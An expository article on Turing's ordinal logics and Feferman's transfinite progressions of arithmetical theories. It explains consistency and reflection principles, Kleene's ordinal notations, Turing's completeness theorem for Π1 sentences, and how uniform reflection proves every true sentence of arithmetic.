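# Turing's ordinal logics and Feferman's transfinite progressions of theories

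## What is a progression of theories, and why does it run along notations for ordinals?

A transfinite progression of theories is a family of axiom systems for arithmetic in which each system adds, as new axioms, statements that the earlier systems are consistent or sound. The family continues past infinitely many steps along the ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. Alan Turing introduced the idea in the late 1930s, under the name "ordinal logics", as a response to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and Solomon Feferman gave it its modern form in 1962. It bears on the old philosophical question of how much arithmetic someone can prove by starting from accepted axioms and repeatedly adding the belief that those axioms are sound.

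### Gödel's theorems and the classes of sentences

The usual starting point is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms describe zero, successor, addition and multiplication, and include an induction axiom for every formula. There are infinitely many axioms, but a program can list them. Kurt Gödel's two theorems of 1931 apply to PA and to every theory T that contains PA and has axioms a program can list. As stated in Welch's *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary* (2012), the first theorem is that if T is consistent, there is a sentence that T neither proves nor refutes. The second is that if T is consistent, it does not prove Con(T), the sentence expressing that no proof from the axioms of T ends in a contradiction.

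Gödel showed how to encode formulas and proofs as numbers, so the consistency of T can be expressed as a sentence about numbers. This sentence, Con(T), means that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of T.

Logicians sort such sentences by their quantifiers. A Π1 sentence consists of "for all" followed by a condition that a computer can check. Fermat's last theorem (for all positive integers x, y, z and all n above 2, xⁿ + yⁿ ≠ zⁿ) and Con(PA) are both Π1. A Π2 sentence has the form "for all ... there exists ...", again followed by a condition that a computer can check. Welch's example is the infinitude of twin primes, meaning that for every n there is a prime p larger than n such that p + 2 is also prime. A Πn sentence has n alternating blocks of quantifiers, starting with "for all". If a Π1 sentence is false, a program that tries one number after another will eventually find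 a counterexample. A counterexample to a Π2 sentence is a number for which some search runs forever, and no finite part of that search can show that it never ends.

If a consistent theory containing PA proves a Π1 sentence, the sentence is true, since PA would otherwise verify a counterexample, making the theory inconsistent. But consistency does not guarantee that the existential sentences a theory proves are true. For example, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA together with the negation of Con(PA) is consistent, yet it proves the false statement that some number encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1.

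### Consistency, local reflection and uniform reflection

So there is reason to add something stronger than Con(T). The candidates are called reflection principles, and Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, define the two that matter here:

- Local reflection, Rfn(T), has one axiom for each sentence φ: if T proves φ, then φ.
- Uniform reflection, RFN(T), has one axiom for each formula φ(x): for every number x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x).

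Local reflection implies consistency. When φ is 0 = 1, the axiom is "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and since T refutes 0 = 1, Con(T) follows. The converse fails if T is sound, meaning that all its theorems are true. When φ is the negation of Con(T), the axiom is "if T refutes Con(T), then Con(T) is false". Together with Con(T), this implies that T does not refute Con(T), which means that T + Con(T) is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, T + Con(T) cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove this instance of local reflection.

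Uniform reflection includes local reflection, since a sentence is just a formula in which x does not occur. An example shows what the quantifier adds. Let φ(x) be the formula "if x encodes a PA proof that some program halts, then that program halts". PA proves each of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. If n encodes no such proof, PA proves this by calculation. If n does encode a proof that a certain program halts, then PA proves that the program halts, because n is the proof. This argument is elementary enough to carry out within PA, so PA proves "for every x, PA proves φ(x)". Uniform reflection turns this into the Π2 sentence "for every x, φ(x)", which means that every program that PA proves to halt does halt. Local reflection gives this only for one named program at a time.

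Local reflection cannot close the gap, however it is used. *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions*, by Michael Rathjen and Wilfried Sieg in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that each local reflection axiom for PA follows from PA plus true Π1 sentences. If PA proves φ, then "if PA proves φ, then φ" is already a theorem. If PA does not prove φ, then "no number encodes a PA proof of φ" is a true Π1 sentence that implies the axiom. If PA with local reflection proved the general statement about halting, then PA plus a single true Π1 sentence π would prove it too, because a proof uses only finitely many axioms. The negation of π says that a search for a counterexample halts. One could therefore prove in PA + π that PA does not prove this negation, because otherwise the search would halt and π would be false. But if PA does not prove the negation of π, then PA +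 π is consistent, so PA + π would prove its own consistency, which is impossible by the second incompleteness theorem.

### Past the finite stages

Whichever principle one adds, the result is again a theory with axioms that a program can list, and Gödel's theorems apply again. Franzén, in *Transfinite Progressions* (2004), remarks that the idea of repeating the step arose naturally when the incompleteness theorem first appeared. With consistency statements the sequence begins:

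- T₀ = PA
- T₁ = T₀ + Con(T₀)
- T₂ = T₁ + Con(T₁), and so on.

If PA is sound, so are all these theories, and each proves more than the one before. Let U be the theory whose axioms are all the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. U proves Con(Tₙ) for every n. But a program can still list U's axioms, so U does not prove Con(U). Logicians place U at stage ω, the first infinite ordinal, and U + Con(U) at stage ω + 1.

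The trouble with "Con(U)" is that a sentence of arithmetic cannot refer directly to an infinite set of axioms. It refers instead to a program that lists them (or, equivalently, a formula that defines the set). At the finite stages, the obvious program is the standard one for PA with a few sentences added. At ω, the program has to handle infinitely many theories at once, and infinitely many different programs list exactly the axioms of U.

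Suppose that one program lists the axioms of T₀, T₁, and so on, interleaving the lists because they are infinite. Another program does the same, but at each step n it also looks for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem among the numbers up to n, and adds the axiom 0 = 1 if it finds one. No counterexample exists, so both programs list the same axioms, but proving that they do amounts to proving Fermat's last theorem. The sentences "the first list is consistent" and "the second list is consistent" are therefore different, and a theory may prove one without proving the other. Turing recognized this in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), where he treated the limit of a sequence of theories as depending on "the rules of formation of their terms", so that one sequence can have several limits. Pakhomov and colleagues call the construction intensional because what a stage proves depends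 on how one describes the earlier stages.

### Ordinals and their names

An ordinal is the type of a well-order, a linear order with no infinite descending sequence. The natural numbers in their usual order have type ω. Moving 0 to the end, so that the order runs 1, 2, 3, ... and then 0, gives type ω + 1. Pairs of numbers, compared by the first entry and then by the second, have type ω², which is infinitely many copies of ω, one after another. Triples give ω³. The smallest ordinal above all the finite powers of ω is ω^ω. It is the type of the order of all polynomials in ω with natural-number coefficients, where the larger of two polynomials is the one with the larger coefficient at the highest power where they differ. Every ordinal other than 0 is either a successor, which has an immediate predecessor (such as ω + 1), or a limit, which does not (such as ω or ω²).

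Each of these orders has a program that decides which of two elements comes first, and an ordinal with such an order is called computable. There are uncountably many countable ordinals but only countably many programs, so most countable ordinals are not computable.

A program cannot take an ordinal as its input, only a finite name for one. If the program is to produce the theory at that ordinal, the name has to carry the information that was missing at ω, that is, a particular way of approaching each limit from below. Stephen Kleene's system of ordinal notations does this. The notations are natural numbers, and Kleene's O is the set of all of them:

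- 1 is the notation for the ordinal 0.
- If a is a notation for an ordinal, 2^a is a notation for its successor.
- If program number e, on the inputs 0, 1, 2, ..., outputs notations a₀, a₁, a₂, ..., each extending the one before, then 3·5^e is a notation for the least ordinal above all of theirs.

Here 2^a extends a, 3·5^e extends every aₙ, and a notation also extends whatever is extended by the notations beneath it.

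Every finite ordinal has exactly one notation. Those for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65536. The ordinal ω has infinitely many notations. A program that outputs 1, 2, 4, 16, ... gives one, and a program that outputs only the notations for even numbers gives another. Rewriting either program without changing its output gives yet another. None of these notations extends another, so O is a tree with a single trunk through the finite ordinals that splits into infinitely many branches at ω and again at every later limit.

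No algorithm can tell whether a given number belongs to O. The definition suggests why, since it requires program e to halt on every input and its outputs to increase, but Turing had a direct argument (for his own system of names), modelled on the Burali-Forti paradox about the "ordinal of all ordinals". Suppose there were such an algorithm. Then a program could run through all numbers and list the members of O as b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on. Another program could add up the corresponding ordinals in order, adding 1 after each, and output notations for the growing sums. These outputs satisfy the third clause of the definition, so O contains a notation for their limit. That limit is larger than the ordinal of every notation on the list, which contradicts the assumption that the list contains all of O. Turing noted that the argument also rules out an algorithm for recognising the members of a set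 that keeps just one name for each ordinal.

### A theory for every number

With O in hand the definition of a progression is short. Write T(a) for the theory at a. Then:

- T(1) = PA
- T(2^a) = T(a) + Con(T(a))
- T(3·5^e) = the union of T(a₀), T(a₁), T(a₂), ..., where program e outputs the aₙ.

Progressions based on reflection put Rfn(T(a)) or RFN(T(a)) in place of Con(T(a)).

This construction is still somewhat circular, because one needs the program that lists T(a) to write down Con(T(a)), and at a limit one needs infinitely many such programs before continuing. One also cannot build the theories only for members of O, because no program can decide which numbers are members. Kleene's recursion theorem removes both obstacles. By this theorem, one can write a program as if it already had access to its own finished code. So let L be a program that takes a number as input and lists axioms.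 On input 1, it lists the axioms of PA. On input 2^a, it lists everything that L lists on input a, plus the sentence "the axioms that L lists on input a are consistent". On input 3·5^e, it runs program e and lists everything that L lists on the outputs. On any other input, it lists the axioms of PA. The recursion theorem guarantees that such an L exists, even though the new axioms mention L. Pakhomov and colleagues get the same effect by using Gödel's diagonal lemma to define a formula Ax(x, y), "y is an axiom of the theory at x", that refers to its own code number. Their progressions run along computable linear orders instead of O.

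L assigns a theory to every number, whether or not the number is a notation. For a in O, induction along the ordinals shows that T(a) is sound. PA is sound. If T(a) is sound, then it is consistent, so Con(T(a)) is true and T(2^a) is also sound. At limits, a union of sound theories that extend one another is sound. This induction does not apply outside O, and Rathjen and Sieg give a case where the theory is inconsistent. The recursion theorem provides a program e whose first output is 2^(3·5^e), the would-be successor of its own limit. The theory at that limit, V, contains the theory at the first output, which has Con(V) as an axiom. So V proves its own consistency, and by the second incompleteness theorem V is inconsistent. Anyone who relies on T(a) therefore relies on the assumption that a is in O, which no algorithm can certify in general.

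### Turing's thesis and Feferman's paper

Turing worked this out at Princeton in his doctoral thesis on ordinal logics. Alonzo Church was the adviser, according to Appel in *Alan Turing's Systems of Logic*, and Welch thinks that Church probably suggested the topic. Turing used formulas of Church's lambda calculus, a notation for computable functions, in place of numbers in O, though *Truth and Turing* points out that one of his two definitions of an ordinal formula is essentially Kleene's. The starting theory was a version of the system of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, which is far stronger than PA, and Turing admitted that he did not know whether all its arithmetical theorems are true. The axioms he added were a form of local reflection, which Rathjen and Sieg describe as restricted to Π2 sentences, and not the bare consistency statements that summaries of the paper often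 report. Turing called these Π2 sentences "number-theoretic theorems" and hoped to prove all the true ones.

Research on ordinal logics then lapsed until the late 1950s, as Feferman (1998) recounts in *Ordinal logics*. Feferman (1962), in *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories*, begins with theories whose axioms a program can list, which are incomplete by Gödel's theorem. The paper describes the set of all true sentences of arithmetic, which by a theorem of Alfred Tarski no arithmetical formula can define, as "quite far removed" from such theories. Feferman replaced the lambda calculus with Kleene's O and treated consistency, local reflection and uniform reflection as different ways to take the same step, so they could be compared. Turing had proved that every true Π1 sentence is a theorem at some notation for ω + 1, and had hoped to cover the true Π2 sentences as well.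 Feferman showed that local reflection is not enough to prove all of them, but that uniform reflection is enough to prove every true sentence of arithmetic.

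## Why did Turing say that his completeness theorem was of no value?

Turing proved that every true Π1 sentence is provable at some notation for ω + 1, one step past the limit of the finite stages of adding consistency statements. He wrote that the result "as usual is of no value". It gives no usable way around Gödel's incompleteness theorem, because the proof constructs, for each sentence, a number that is a notation only if the sentence is true. Anyone who wants to rely on that notation must therefore already know that the sentence is true.

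The theorem is compatible with Gödel's incompleteness theorem because different true Π1 sentences need different notations. As Pakhomov and colleagues point out, no single notation works for all of them, since a consistent theory whose axioms a program can list always leaves some true Π1 sentence unproved.

### The proof

Let θ be the sentence "for every x, ψ(x)", where a computer can check ψ(x) for each x. By the recursion theorem, there is a program with number e that can use its own number. On input n, it checks ψ(0), ψ(1), ..., ψ(n).

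- If all of them hold, it outputs the notation for n.
- If one of them fails, it outputs 2^(3·5^e), the would-be successor of its own limit.

Write ℓ for 3·5^e. If θ is true, the program outputs 1, 2, 4, 16 and so on forever, so ℓ is a notation for ω and 2^ℓ is a notation for ω + 1. The theory T(2^ℓ) is T(ℓ) + Con(T(ℓ)), and it proves θ as follows:

1. Suppose θ is false. Then ψ(m) fails for some m, and on input m the program outputs 2^ℓ.
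2. T(ℓ) then contains T(2^ℓ), which has Con(T(ℓ)) as an axiom.
3. T(ℓ) therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are elementary enough to carry out in PA, so PA proves "if θ is false, then T(ℓ) is inconsistent".
5. T(2^ℓ) has the axiom that T(ℓ) is consistent, so it proves θ.

None of these five steps uses the truth of θ. Finding e is also mechanical, so a program can turn any Π1 sentence, true or false, into a number whose theory proves it. The truth of θ decides only whether that number belongs to Kleene's O, and so whether there is any reason to trust the theory.

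In Turing's slightly different version, the program that finds a counterexample then outputs an expression that equals its own successor. The proof uses only one of his local reflection axioms, the one for a contradiction, which amounts to consistency. He asserted step 4 without writing it out.

### Fermat's last theorem and the Fermat numbers

Turing's example was Fermat's last theorem, which was still open in 1939. On input n, the program checks all values of x, y, z and the exponent up to n. Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s that no counterexample exists, so the program outputs the notations for 0, 1, 2, ... and ℓ is a notation for ω. T(2^ℓ) then proves Fermat's last theorem in the five steps above. Anyone could have written down the program and the five steps in 1939, but nobody had a reason to believe that ℓ is a notation, because that requires a proof of Fermat's last theorem. Turing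 wrote that "the truth of the theorem would really be assumed" by accepting ℓ.

Fermat believed that every number of the form 2^(2^n) + 1 is prime. For n from 0 to 4 the numbers are 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65537, which are all prime, and the program for this claim outputs 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65536. On input 5 it reaches 4294967297, which equals 641 × 6700417, and from then on it outputs 2^ℓ. So ℓ is not a notation, because a notation for a limit has to come after everything its program outputs, and 2^ℓ would come after ℓ. T(ℓ) contains the axiom Con(T(ℓ)), so it is inconsistent. T(2^ℓ) still proves, by the same five steps, that all these numbers are prime, but it also proves that they are not all prime. The first five outputs are the same as those of the program for Fermat's last theorem, so checking only those would not reveal the difference.

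### What the consistency axioms contribute

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the infinitely many consistency statements, one for each finite stage, play no role in the proof. PA with the single extra axiom Con(T(ℓ)) already proves θ, and that axiom is strong only because of how program e describes T(ℓ). When θ is true, T(ℓ) has the same theorems as the theory at any other notation for ω.

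One can get the same effect without ordinals, by describing the axioms of PA in a deviant way. Let Ax(v) be the usual formula for "v encodes an axiom of PA", and let Ax′(v) be the formula:

- Ax(v), or v encodes the sentence 0 = 1 and there is an x for which ψ(x) fails.

If θ is true, Ax′ picks out exactly the axioms of PA. If θ is false, Ax′ also picks out 0 = 1. PA therefore proves that if the theory with the axioms Ax′ is consistent, then θ is true. Adding this one consistency statement to PA is enough to prove θ, and when θ is true, the statement is about PA itself under an odd description of its axioms.

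The theorem needs ω + 1 only because Kleene's notations do not allow an unusual description before ω. At ω + 1, the new consistency statement makes that description affect what the theory proves. Walsh (2021) writes in *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories* that the proof does not use the consistency statements at all. That is slightly too strong, since the proof uses the last one, but only to recover what was built into the description.

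Georg Kreisel later found a similar construction for induction along well-orders. Beklemishev and Pakhomov call it a "rather cheap trick" in *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024). The construction keeps the natural numbers in their usual order up to the first counterexample to θ, then puts all later numbers after them in reverse. If θ is true, this is the usual order, of type ω. For the false claim about Fermat numbers, the order begins 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and ends ..., 8, 7, 6, so 6, 7, 8, ... is an infinite descending sequence. Even a weak theory can prove θ from the principle of induction along this order, but one has no reason to accept the principle without first accepting θ.

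### Completeness against invariance

The words "as usual" in Turing's verdict probably refer to an earlier result in the same paper about Comp, an ordinal logic that is complete for all Π2 sentences but plainly useless. A Π2 sentence asserts that each of infinitely many searches succeeds. Given such a sentence, we can write a program that orders the natural numbers in the usual way, except that before comparing m and n it waits for search m and search n to succeed. If the sentence is true, the program defines an order of type ω. If it is false, some comparisons never finish. Comp accepts a sentence when someone supplies exactly this program as the name of an ordinal. Turing concluded that any objection to an ordinal logic must rest on "something more subtle than incompleteness". He had been thinking of large ordinals with simple names, but was getting "small ordinals expressed in a very complex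 and artificial way".

This also ended his hope of ranking theorems by "depth", with a theorem counting as deeper if it needs a larger ordinal. At ω + 1 the progression already proves every true Π1 sentence, including, as Beklemishev and Pakhomov note, the consistency of theories at notations for far larger ordinals. The ranking makes sense only if the progression is invariant, meaning that notations for the same ordinal always give theories with the same theorems, and Turing's progression is not. If a is any notation for ω + 1, then Con(T(a)) is a true Π1 sentence that T(a) does not prove, but some other notation for ω + 1 gives a theory that does.

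Turing showed that a better choice of ordinal logic would not help. Suppose an ordinal logic is invariant and keeps proving more as the ordinals grow. Then it proves some sentence B at ω^ω + 1 but at no smaller ordinal. Take any Π2 sentence A and run its searches in order, starting each one only when the previous one has succeeded. Let mₙ be the number of the search in progress after n steps. A program can use these numbers to build a name for the infinite sum ω^(m₁) + ω^(m₂) + ω^(m₃) + ....

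If A is true, the exponents grow without bound and the sum is ω^ω. If search m never succeeds, the exponent stays at m and the sum is ω^(m+1). Either way, the sum is an ordinal. By invariance, the logic proves B at the next ordinal after the sum exactly when A is true. A program could then list all true Π2 sentences by looking for proofs of B, which is impossible.

So an invariant ordinal logic proves nothing new beyond some ordinal. Turing sharpened this by showing that such a logic already proves all its theorems below ω or below ω², depending on the system of names for ordinals. A single program can list everything the logic proves below that bound, so by Gödel's theorem the logic is incomplete. Turing concluded that "with almost any reasonable notation for ordinals, completeness is incompatible with invariance".

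He also had an example of an invariant logic, based on an idea of David Hilbert's. *Principia Mathematica* arranges its objects in levels called types, and this logic continues the types along the ordinals. Since each proof uses only finitely many types, one can renumber them, so the logic already proves at ω everything it proves about numbers at any ordinal.

Turing saw that one way to keep part of the ranking by depth meaningful is to fix a single notation for a large ordinal and use only the notations below it. But all the theories are then contained in one theory, which cannot prove every true Π1 sentence.

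### Intuition and ingenuity

In section 11 of the paper, Turing explained what ordinal logics were for. He divided mathematical reasoning into two faculties, intuition and ingenuity. Intuition is the ability to make spontaneous judgments without conscious reasoning. Ingenuity is the ability to arrange propositions, and perhaps draw figures, so that the remaining intuitive steps are hard to doubt. A formal system requires intuition only at the start, when people accept its axioms and rules. After that, finding a proof takes only ingenuity. Turing was willing to assume an unlimited supply of ingenuity because patience can replace it. A program can list every proof in the system, and one can wait for the right one to appear.

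Before Gödel, some people had hoped that a finite set of rules would make intuition unnecessary. Since that is impossible, Turing wanted to confine intuition to one kind of step. The user of an ordinal logic judges that certain expressions name ordinals, and everything else is mechanical. He wanted the steps that rely on intuition to be clearly identifiable and to strain it as little as possible.

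The proof of the completeness theorem meets the first demand but badly fails the second. We can easily see that the usual order of pairs of numbers is a well-order, but we can see that ℓ is a notation only by seeing that program e never finds a counterexample. The one intuitive step is therefore as hard as the whole theorem, and the five steps left to ingenuity are routine.

Turing still held that intuition is indispensable. Sieg (2020), in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, cites letters of about 1940 to the mathematician Max Newman, in which Turing distinguished a "fairly definite idea of a true formula" from the idea of a provable one. He added that one can bring provability as close to truth as one likes by choosing a suitable machine to produce the proofs. The completeness theorem illustrates that this may be of little help to the person who has to choose the machine.

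### Why local reflection does not reach the Π2 sentences

Turing singled out the Π2 sentences because they include statements that a new rule of inference proves nothing beyond the old rules. Such a statement is Π2 because it means that for every result of the new rule there exists a proof by the old ones. Turing wrote that the completeness of his progression for Π2 sentences was "to be expected", but that he could not prove it.

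Turing defined completeness only for Π2 sentences, and he warned that similar logics for theorems that are "too general" would never be complete. Beklemishev and Pakhomov state his conjecture with this narrower scope, but some papers credit him with a bolder one. According to Pakhomov and colleagues, he conjectured that local reflection eventually proves every true sentence of arithmetic.

Even the narrower conjecture is false, as Feferman showed. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the progression with a single theory S, which consists of PA and all true Π1 sentences. S is sound, although no program can list its axioms. In a progression based on local reflection, S proves everything that T(a) proves, for every a in O. The argument is by induction along the notations:

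- At the start, T(1) is PA, which is part of S.
- At a successor, T(2^a) adds the local reflection axioms for T(a). As with PA, each of them follows either from a theorem of T(a), which S proves by the induction hypothesis, or from a true Π1 sentence, which is an axiom of S.
- At a limit, the theory is a union of theories whose theorems S already proves.

So local reflection cannot prove anything that S cannot prove. For example, adding a true Π1 sentence to PA is never enough to prove that every program PA proves to halt does halt.

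A more general argument works for any sound starting theory whose axioms a program can list. S proves φ if there exists a proof of φ from PA and some Π1 sentences such that, for every number n, n is not a counterexample to any of those sentences. This condition has the form "there exists ... for all ...", which logicians call Σ2, so "S does not prove φ" is Π2. Gödel's method then gives a Π2 sentence γ that is equivalent to "S does not prove γ". If S proved γ, then γ would be false, which is impossible because S is sound. So S does not prove γ, and γ is true.

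Conversely, Turing's theorem shows that every true Π1 sentence is provable at some notation. The sentences that local reflection proves at some notation are therefore exactly the consequences of S. The same holds for consistency statements, so local reflection proves nothing more than consistency does if any notation in O is allowed.

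## How does uniform reflection prove every true sentence of arithmetic?

Solomon Feferman proved in 1962 that if a progression starts with PA and adds the uniform reflection principle RFN(T(a)) at each successor step, then every true sentence of arithmetic is provable at some notation in Kleene's O. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the notation in Feferman's proof is always for an ordinal below ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Uniform reflection proves more than local reflection because it lets us infer a general statement from infinitely many proofs of its instances.

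### The ω-rule and Feferman's proof

The ω-rule lets us infer "for every x, A(x)" from the infinitely many premises A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. PA with this rule proves every true sentence. A true "for every" sentence follows from its instances, a true "there exists" sentence follows from any true instance, and these instances can be broken down in the same way until we reach sentences that a computer can check. But the proof is an infinite tree, and in general no program can produce it this way, because doing so requires knowing which instances are true.

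The recursive ω-rule allows inferring ∀n A(n) only when a program outputs, for each n, a proof of A(n). Franzén (2003), in *The recursive omega rule*, credits Joseph Shoenfield with showing in 1959 that PA with this restricted rule still proves every true sentence. Pakhomov and colleagues trace the result to a 1956 paper by Kurt Schütte.

Feferman took Shoenfield's theorem and replaced each use of the rule with steps of uniform reflection. Frittaion, in *Iterating reflection over intuitionistic arithmetic*, explains why this is hard. Suppose we have found, for each n, a notation at which A(n) is provable, and let d be a notation for a limit above all of them. Then T(d) proves A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. But to use reflection at the next step, T(2^d) has to prove the general statement "for every n, T(d) proves A(n)", and the truth of that statement doesn't guarantee that T(2^d) proves it.

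Feferman overcame this with intricate uses of the recursion theorem. As in Turing's proof, the notations describe a theory's axioms in a way that is correct only if a certain sentence is true, but Feferman nested such descriptions inside one another. Pakhomov and colleagues suggest that the proof is not widely known because it is so difficult.

### Turning a sentence into an order

Pakhomov and colleagues give a much shorter proof, in which the progression runs along a computable linear order instead of notations in O. It has three steps:

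1. Turn the sentence φ into a computable order L that is a well-order exactly when φ is true.
2. Show that reflection iterated along L, with one extra element at the top, proves transfinite induction along L.
3. Use that induction to prove φ.

As an example of the first step, let φ be "every number has a larger prime". PA already proves φ by Euclid's argument, but the construction doesn't use this proof, and it works the same way for "every number has a larger twin prime".

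For each n, go through the candidates n, n + 1, n + 2 and so on until one is a prime larger than n. L has an element (n, k) for each candidate k that fails before the first success. For n = 7, the candidates 7, 8, 9 and 10 fail and 11 succeeds, so there are four elements. L puts the elements for smaller n first. Among the elements for the same n, it puts later candidates first:

(0,1), (0,0), (1,1), (2,2), (3,4), (3,3), (4,4), (5,6), (5,5), (6,6), (7,10), (7,9), (7,8), (7,7), ...

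Every search succeeds, so each n contributes a finite chain and L has type ω. If some n had no larger prime, its search would never end, and (n, n), (n, n+1), (n, n+2), ... would be an infinite descending sequence. PA can prove that L is a linear order without determining whether every search ends.

For sentences with more quantifiers, the proof uses a tree. Let φ be "for every x there is a y such that for every z, θ(x, y, z)", where a computer can check θ. A refutation of φ consists of an x and numbers z₀, z₁, z₂, ... such that θ(x, 0, z₀), θ(x, 1, z₁), θ(x, 2, z₂), ... are all false. The finite sequences x, z₀, ..., zₙ that meet this condition as far as they go form a tree, and a computer can check whether a given sequence belongs to it. If φ is true, each x has some y that works for every z, so no sequence in the tree that starts with x can include an entry for that y. The tree therefore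 has an infinite branch exactly when φ is false.

The Kleene–Brouwer order is a linear order on the sequences in the tree. It places each sequence after all its extensions and orders any other two sequences by the first entry where they differ. This order is a well-order exactly when the tree has no infinite branch.

### From reflection to transfinite induction

PA cannot express "L is a well-order", because that is a statement about all subsets of L. The closest substitute in PA is transfinite induction along L, written TI(L), which has one axiom for each formula P(x). P is progressive if it holds at an element of L whenever it holds at all earlier elements. The axiom for P is that if P is progressive, then P holds at every element of L. When L is the usual order of the natural numbers, this is ordinary induction.

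We add a new element t at the top of L. For each element a, including t, let R(a) be PA together with RFN(R(b)) for every b before a. As with notations, a formula that refers to its own code number makes this definition precise. The theory R(t) + RFN(R(t)) will prove φ.

The main claim is that whenever b comes before a, R(a) proves induction below b: if P is progressive, then P holds at every element before b. The obvious proof would be by induction along L, but that would assume that L is a well-order. Pakhomov and colleagues use Löb's theorem of 1955 instead:

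- If PA proves "if PA proves θ, then θ", then PA proves θ.

Löb's theorem follows from the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves "if PA proves θ, then θ". Then PA + ¬θ proves that PA does not prove θ, which amounts to proving that PA + ¬θ is consistent. A theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so PA + ¬θ is inconsistent and PA proves θ.

By Löb's theorem, anyone trying to prove the claim in PA may assume that PA already proves it. The proof then goes as follows, for elements b before a and a formula P:

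1. By assumption, PA proves the claim. So PA proves "for every c before b, R(b) proves induction for P below c".
2. R(a) contains PA and RFN(R(b)). So R(a) proves "for every c before b, induction for P holds below c".
3. R(a) can now reason as follows. Suppose P is progressive and c comes before b. Then P holds at every element before c, and therefore at c. So P holds at every element before b.

PA proves the claim by Löb's theorem, and the claim is true because PA is sound. The same three steps with t in place of b show that R(t) + RFN(R(t)) proves induction below t, which is TI(L).

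The second step needs uniform reflection because it draws a conclusion about all c before b at once. Local reflection would give induction only below one named c at a time. In the example about primes, that is enough to show that there is a prime larger than 7, and one larger than 8, but not that every number has a larger prime.

### From induction to the sentence

The last step is easy in the example. Suppose some n has no larger prime, and let P(x) be "x is not one of the elements (n, k)". P is progressive, because whenever it fails at (n, k) it also fails at the earlier element (n, k+1). By TI(L), P holds everywhere. But P fails at (n, n), a contradiction, so every n has a larger prime.

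The general case is similar. If φ is false, the tree of attempted refutations has an infinite branch. An arithmetical formula can define such a branch, for instance the one that always takes the smallest z that works. Induction for the formula "x is not on this branch" then gives a contradiction.

Pakhomov and colleagues carry out this step in ACA₀, a theory that extends PA with sets of numbers defined by arithmetical formulas. ACA₀ proves that φ is equivalent to the statement that L is a well-order. Adding this statement to ACA₀ yields the same arithmetical theorems as adding TI(L) to PA. They note that Feferman did not yet have such results about ACA₀ in 1962.

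### The same proof for a false sentence

None of the three steps assumes that φ is true. Suppose φ is the false sentence "every number has a larger even prime". The search succeeds for 0 and 1 but never ends for 2, so L contains the infinite descending sequence (2,2), (2,3), (2,4), .... PA still proves that L is a linear order, and the argument from Löb's theorem still works, so R(t) + RFN(R(t)) proves φ. Since PA refutes φ, the theory R(t) + RFN(R(t)) is inconsistent.

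The only problem is that L is not a well-order. Only when L is a well-order can we use induction along L to show that all the theories are sound, and so that φ is true. The proof therefore uses the truth of φ only to ensure that L is a well-order, just as Turing's proof used it only to ensure that a number is a notation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise notes that in Feferman's original version, recognizing a suitable notation is at least as hard as recognizing that the sentence is true.

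A false sentence can still lead to a consistent theory. Let φ be "ZF is inconsistent", where ZF is the standard theory of sets, and assume that ZF is consistent. The search for a contradiction in ZF never ends, so L is an infinite descending sequence. But ZF can prove that if φ were true, L would be finite and R(t) + RFN(R(t)) would be sound. If that theory were inconsistent, ZF could prove that it was, and so prove that φ is false, which means that ZF is consistent. A consistent ZF cannot prove its own consistency, so the theory is consistent, although it proves the false sentence φ.

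Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies*, present a similar construction by Albert Visser, an infinite sequence of consistent theories in which each proves uniform reflection for the next. Call a theory 2-consistent if it is consistent with the set of all true Π2 sentences. Łełyk and Walsh also discuss the result that no program can list an infinite sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. So if a program can list a descending sequence in L, the theories along it cannot all be 2-consistent, even if they are all consistent. Łełyk and Walsh extend this result to some sequences that a formula can define but no program can list.

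### One reflection step for each use of the ω-rule

A second proof by Pakhomov and colleagues is closer to Feferman's idea. It uses only Löb's theorem and Schütte's search trees, both of which were available to him.

A search tree starts from a list that contains only φ. If the next sentence to examine is "for every x, θ(x)", the tree splits into infinitely many branches, one for each instance θ(0), θ(1), θ(2) and so on. If it is "there is an x such that θ(x)", the sentence stays on the list and the next untried instance joins it. A branch ends when its list contains a true sentence that a computer can check. For "every number has a larger prime", the branch for 7 ends when its list includes "11 is a prime larger than 7".

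If φ is true, every branch ends, and the tree is a proof with the recursive ω-rule when read from the ends of the branches back to φ. Each list means that at least one of its sentences is true, and each infinite split is one use of the rule.

The progression runs along the Kleene–Brouwer order of this tree. At an infinite split, the theories further down the tree prove the lists for θ(0), θ(1), θ(2), .... Löb's theorem again lets us assume that PA proves this for all n at once. One step of uniform reflection then gives the list with "for every x, θ(x)", so each use of the ω-rule takes one reflection step. *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) reports that Ulf Schmerl cited Feferman's theorem as evidence that uniform reflection is a formal counterpart of the ω-rule.

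For a true sentence built up in k logical steps, the order of the search tree has type below ω^(ω·(k+1)). So orders of type below ω^(ω²) are enough for all true sentences, and this bound is well below Feferman's.

### How long the order has to be

Logicians had long expected a bound of ω^ω, but the published arguments for it had gaps. Shoenfield stated that at most ω^ω uses of the recursive ω-rule are necessary, relying on a paper by Kreisel, Shoenfield and Wang. Franzén pointed out that this paper proved the required theorem for a different order and without the bound. Fenstad offered a new proof of completeness in *On the completeness of some transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories* (1968). Pakhomov and colleagues report that Fenstad claimed a bound similar to theirs, but that Steven Savitt found a mistake in the proof the following year.

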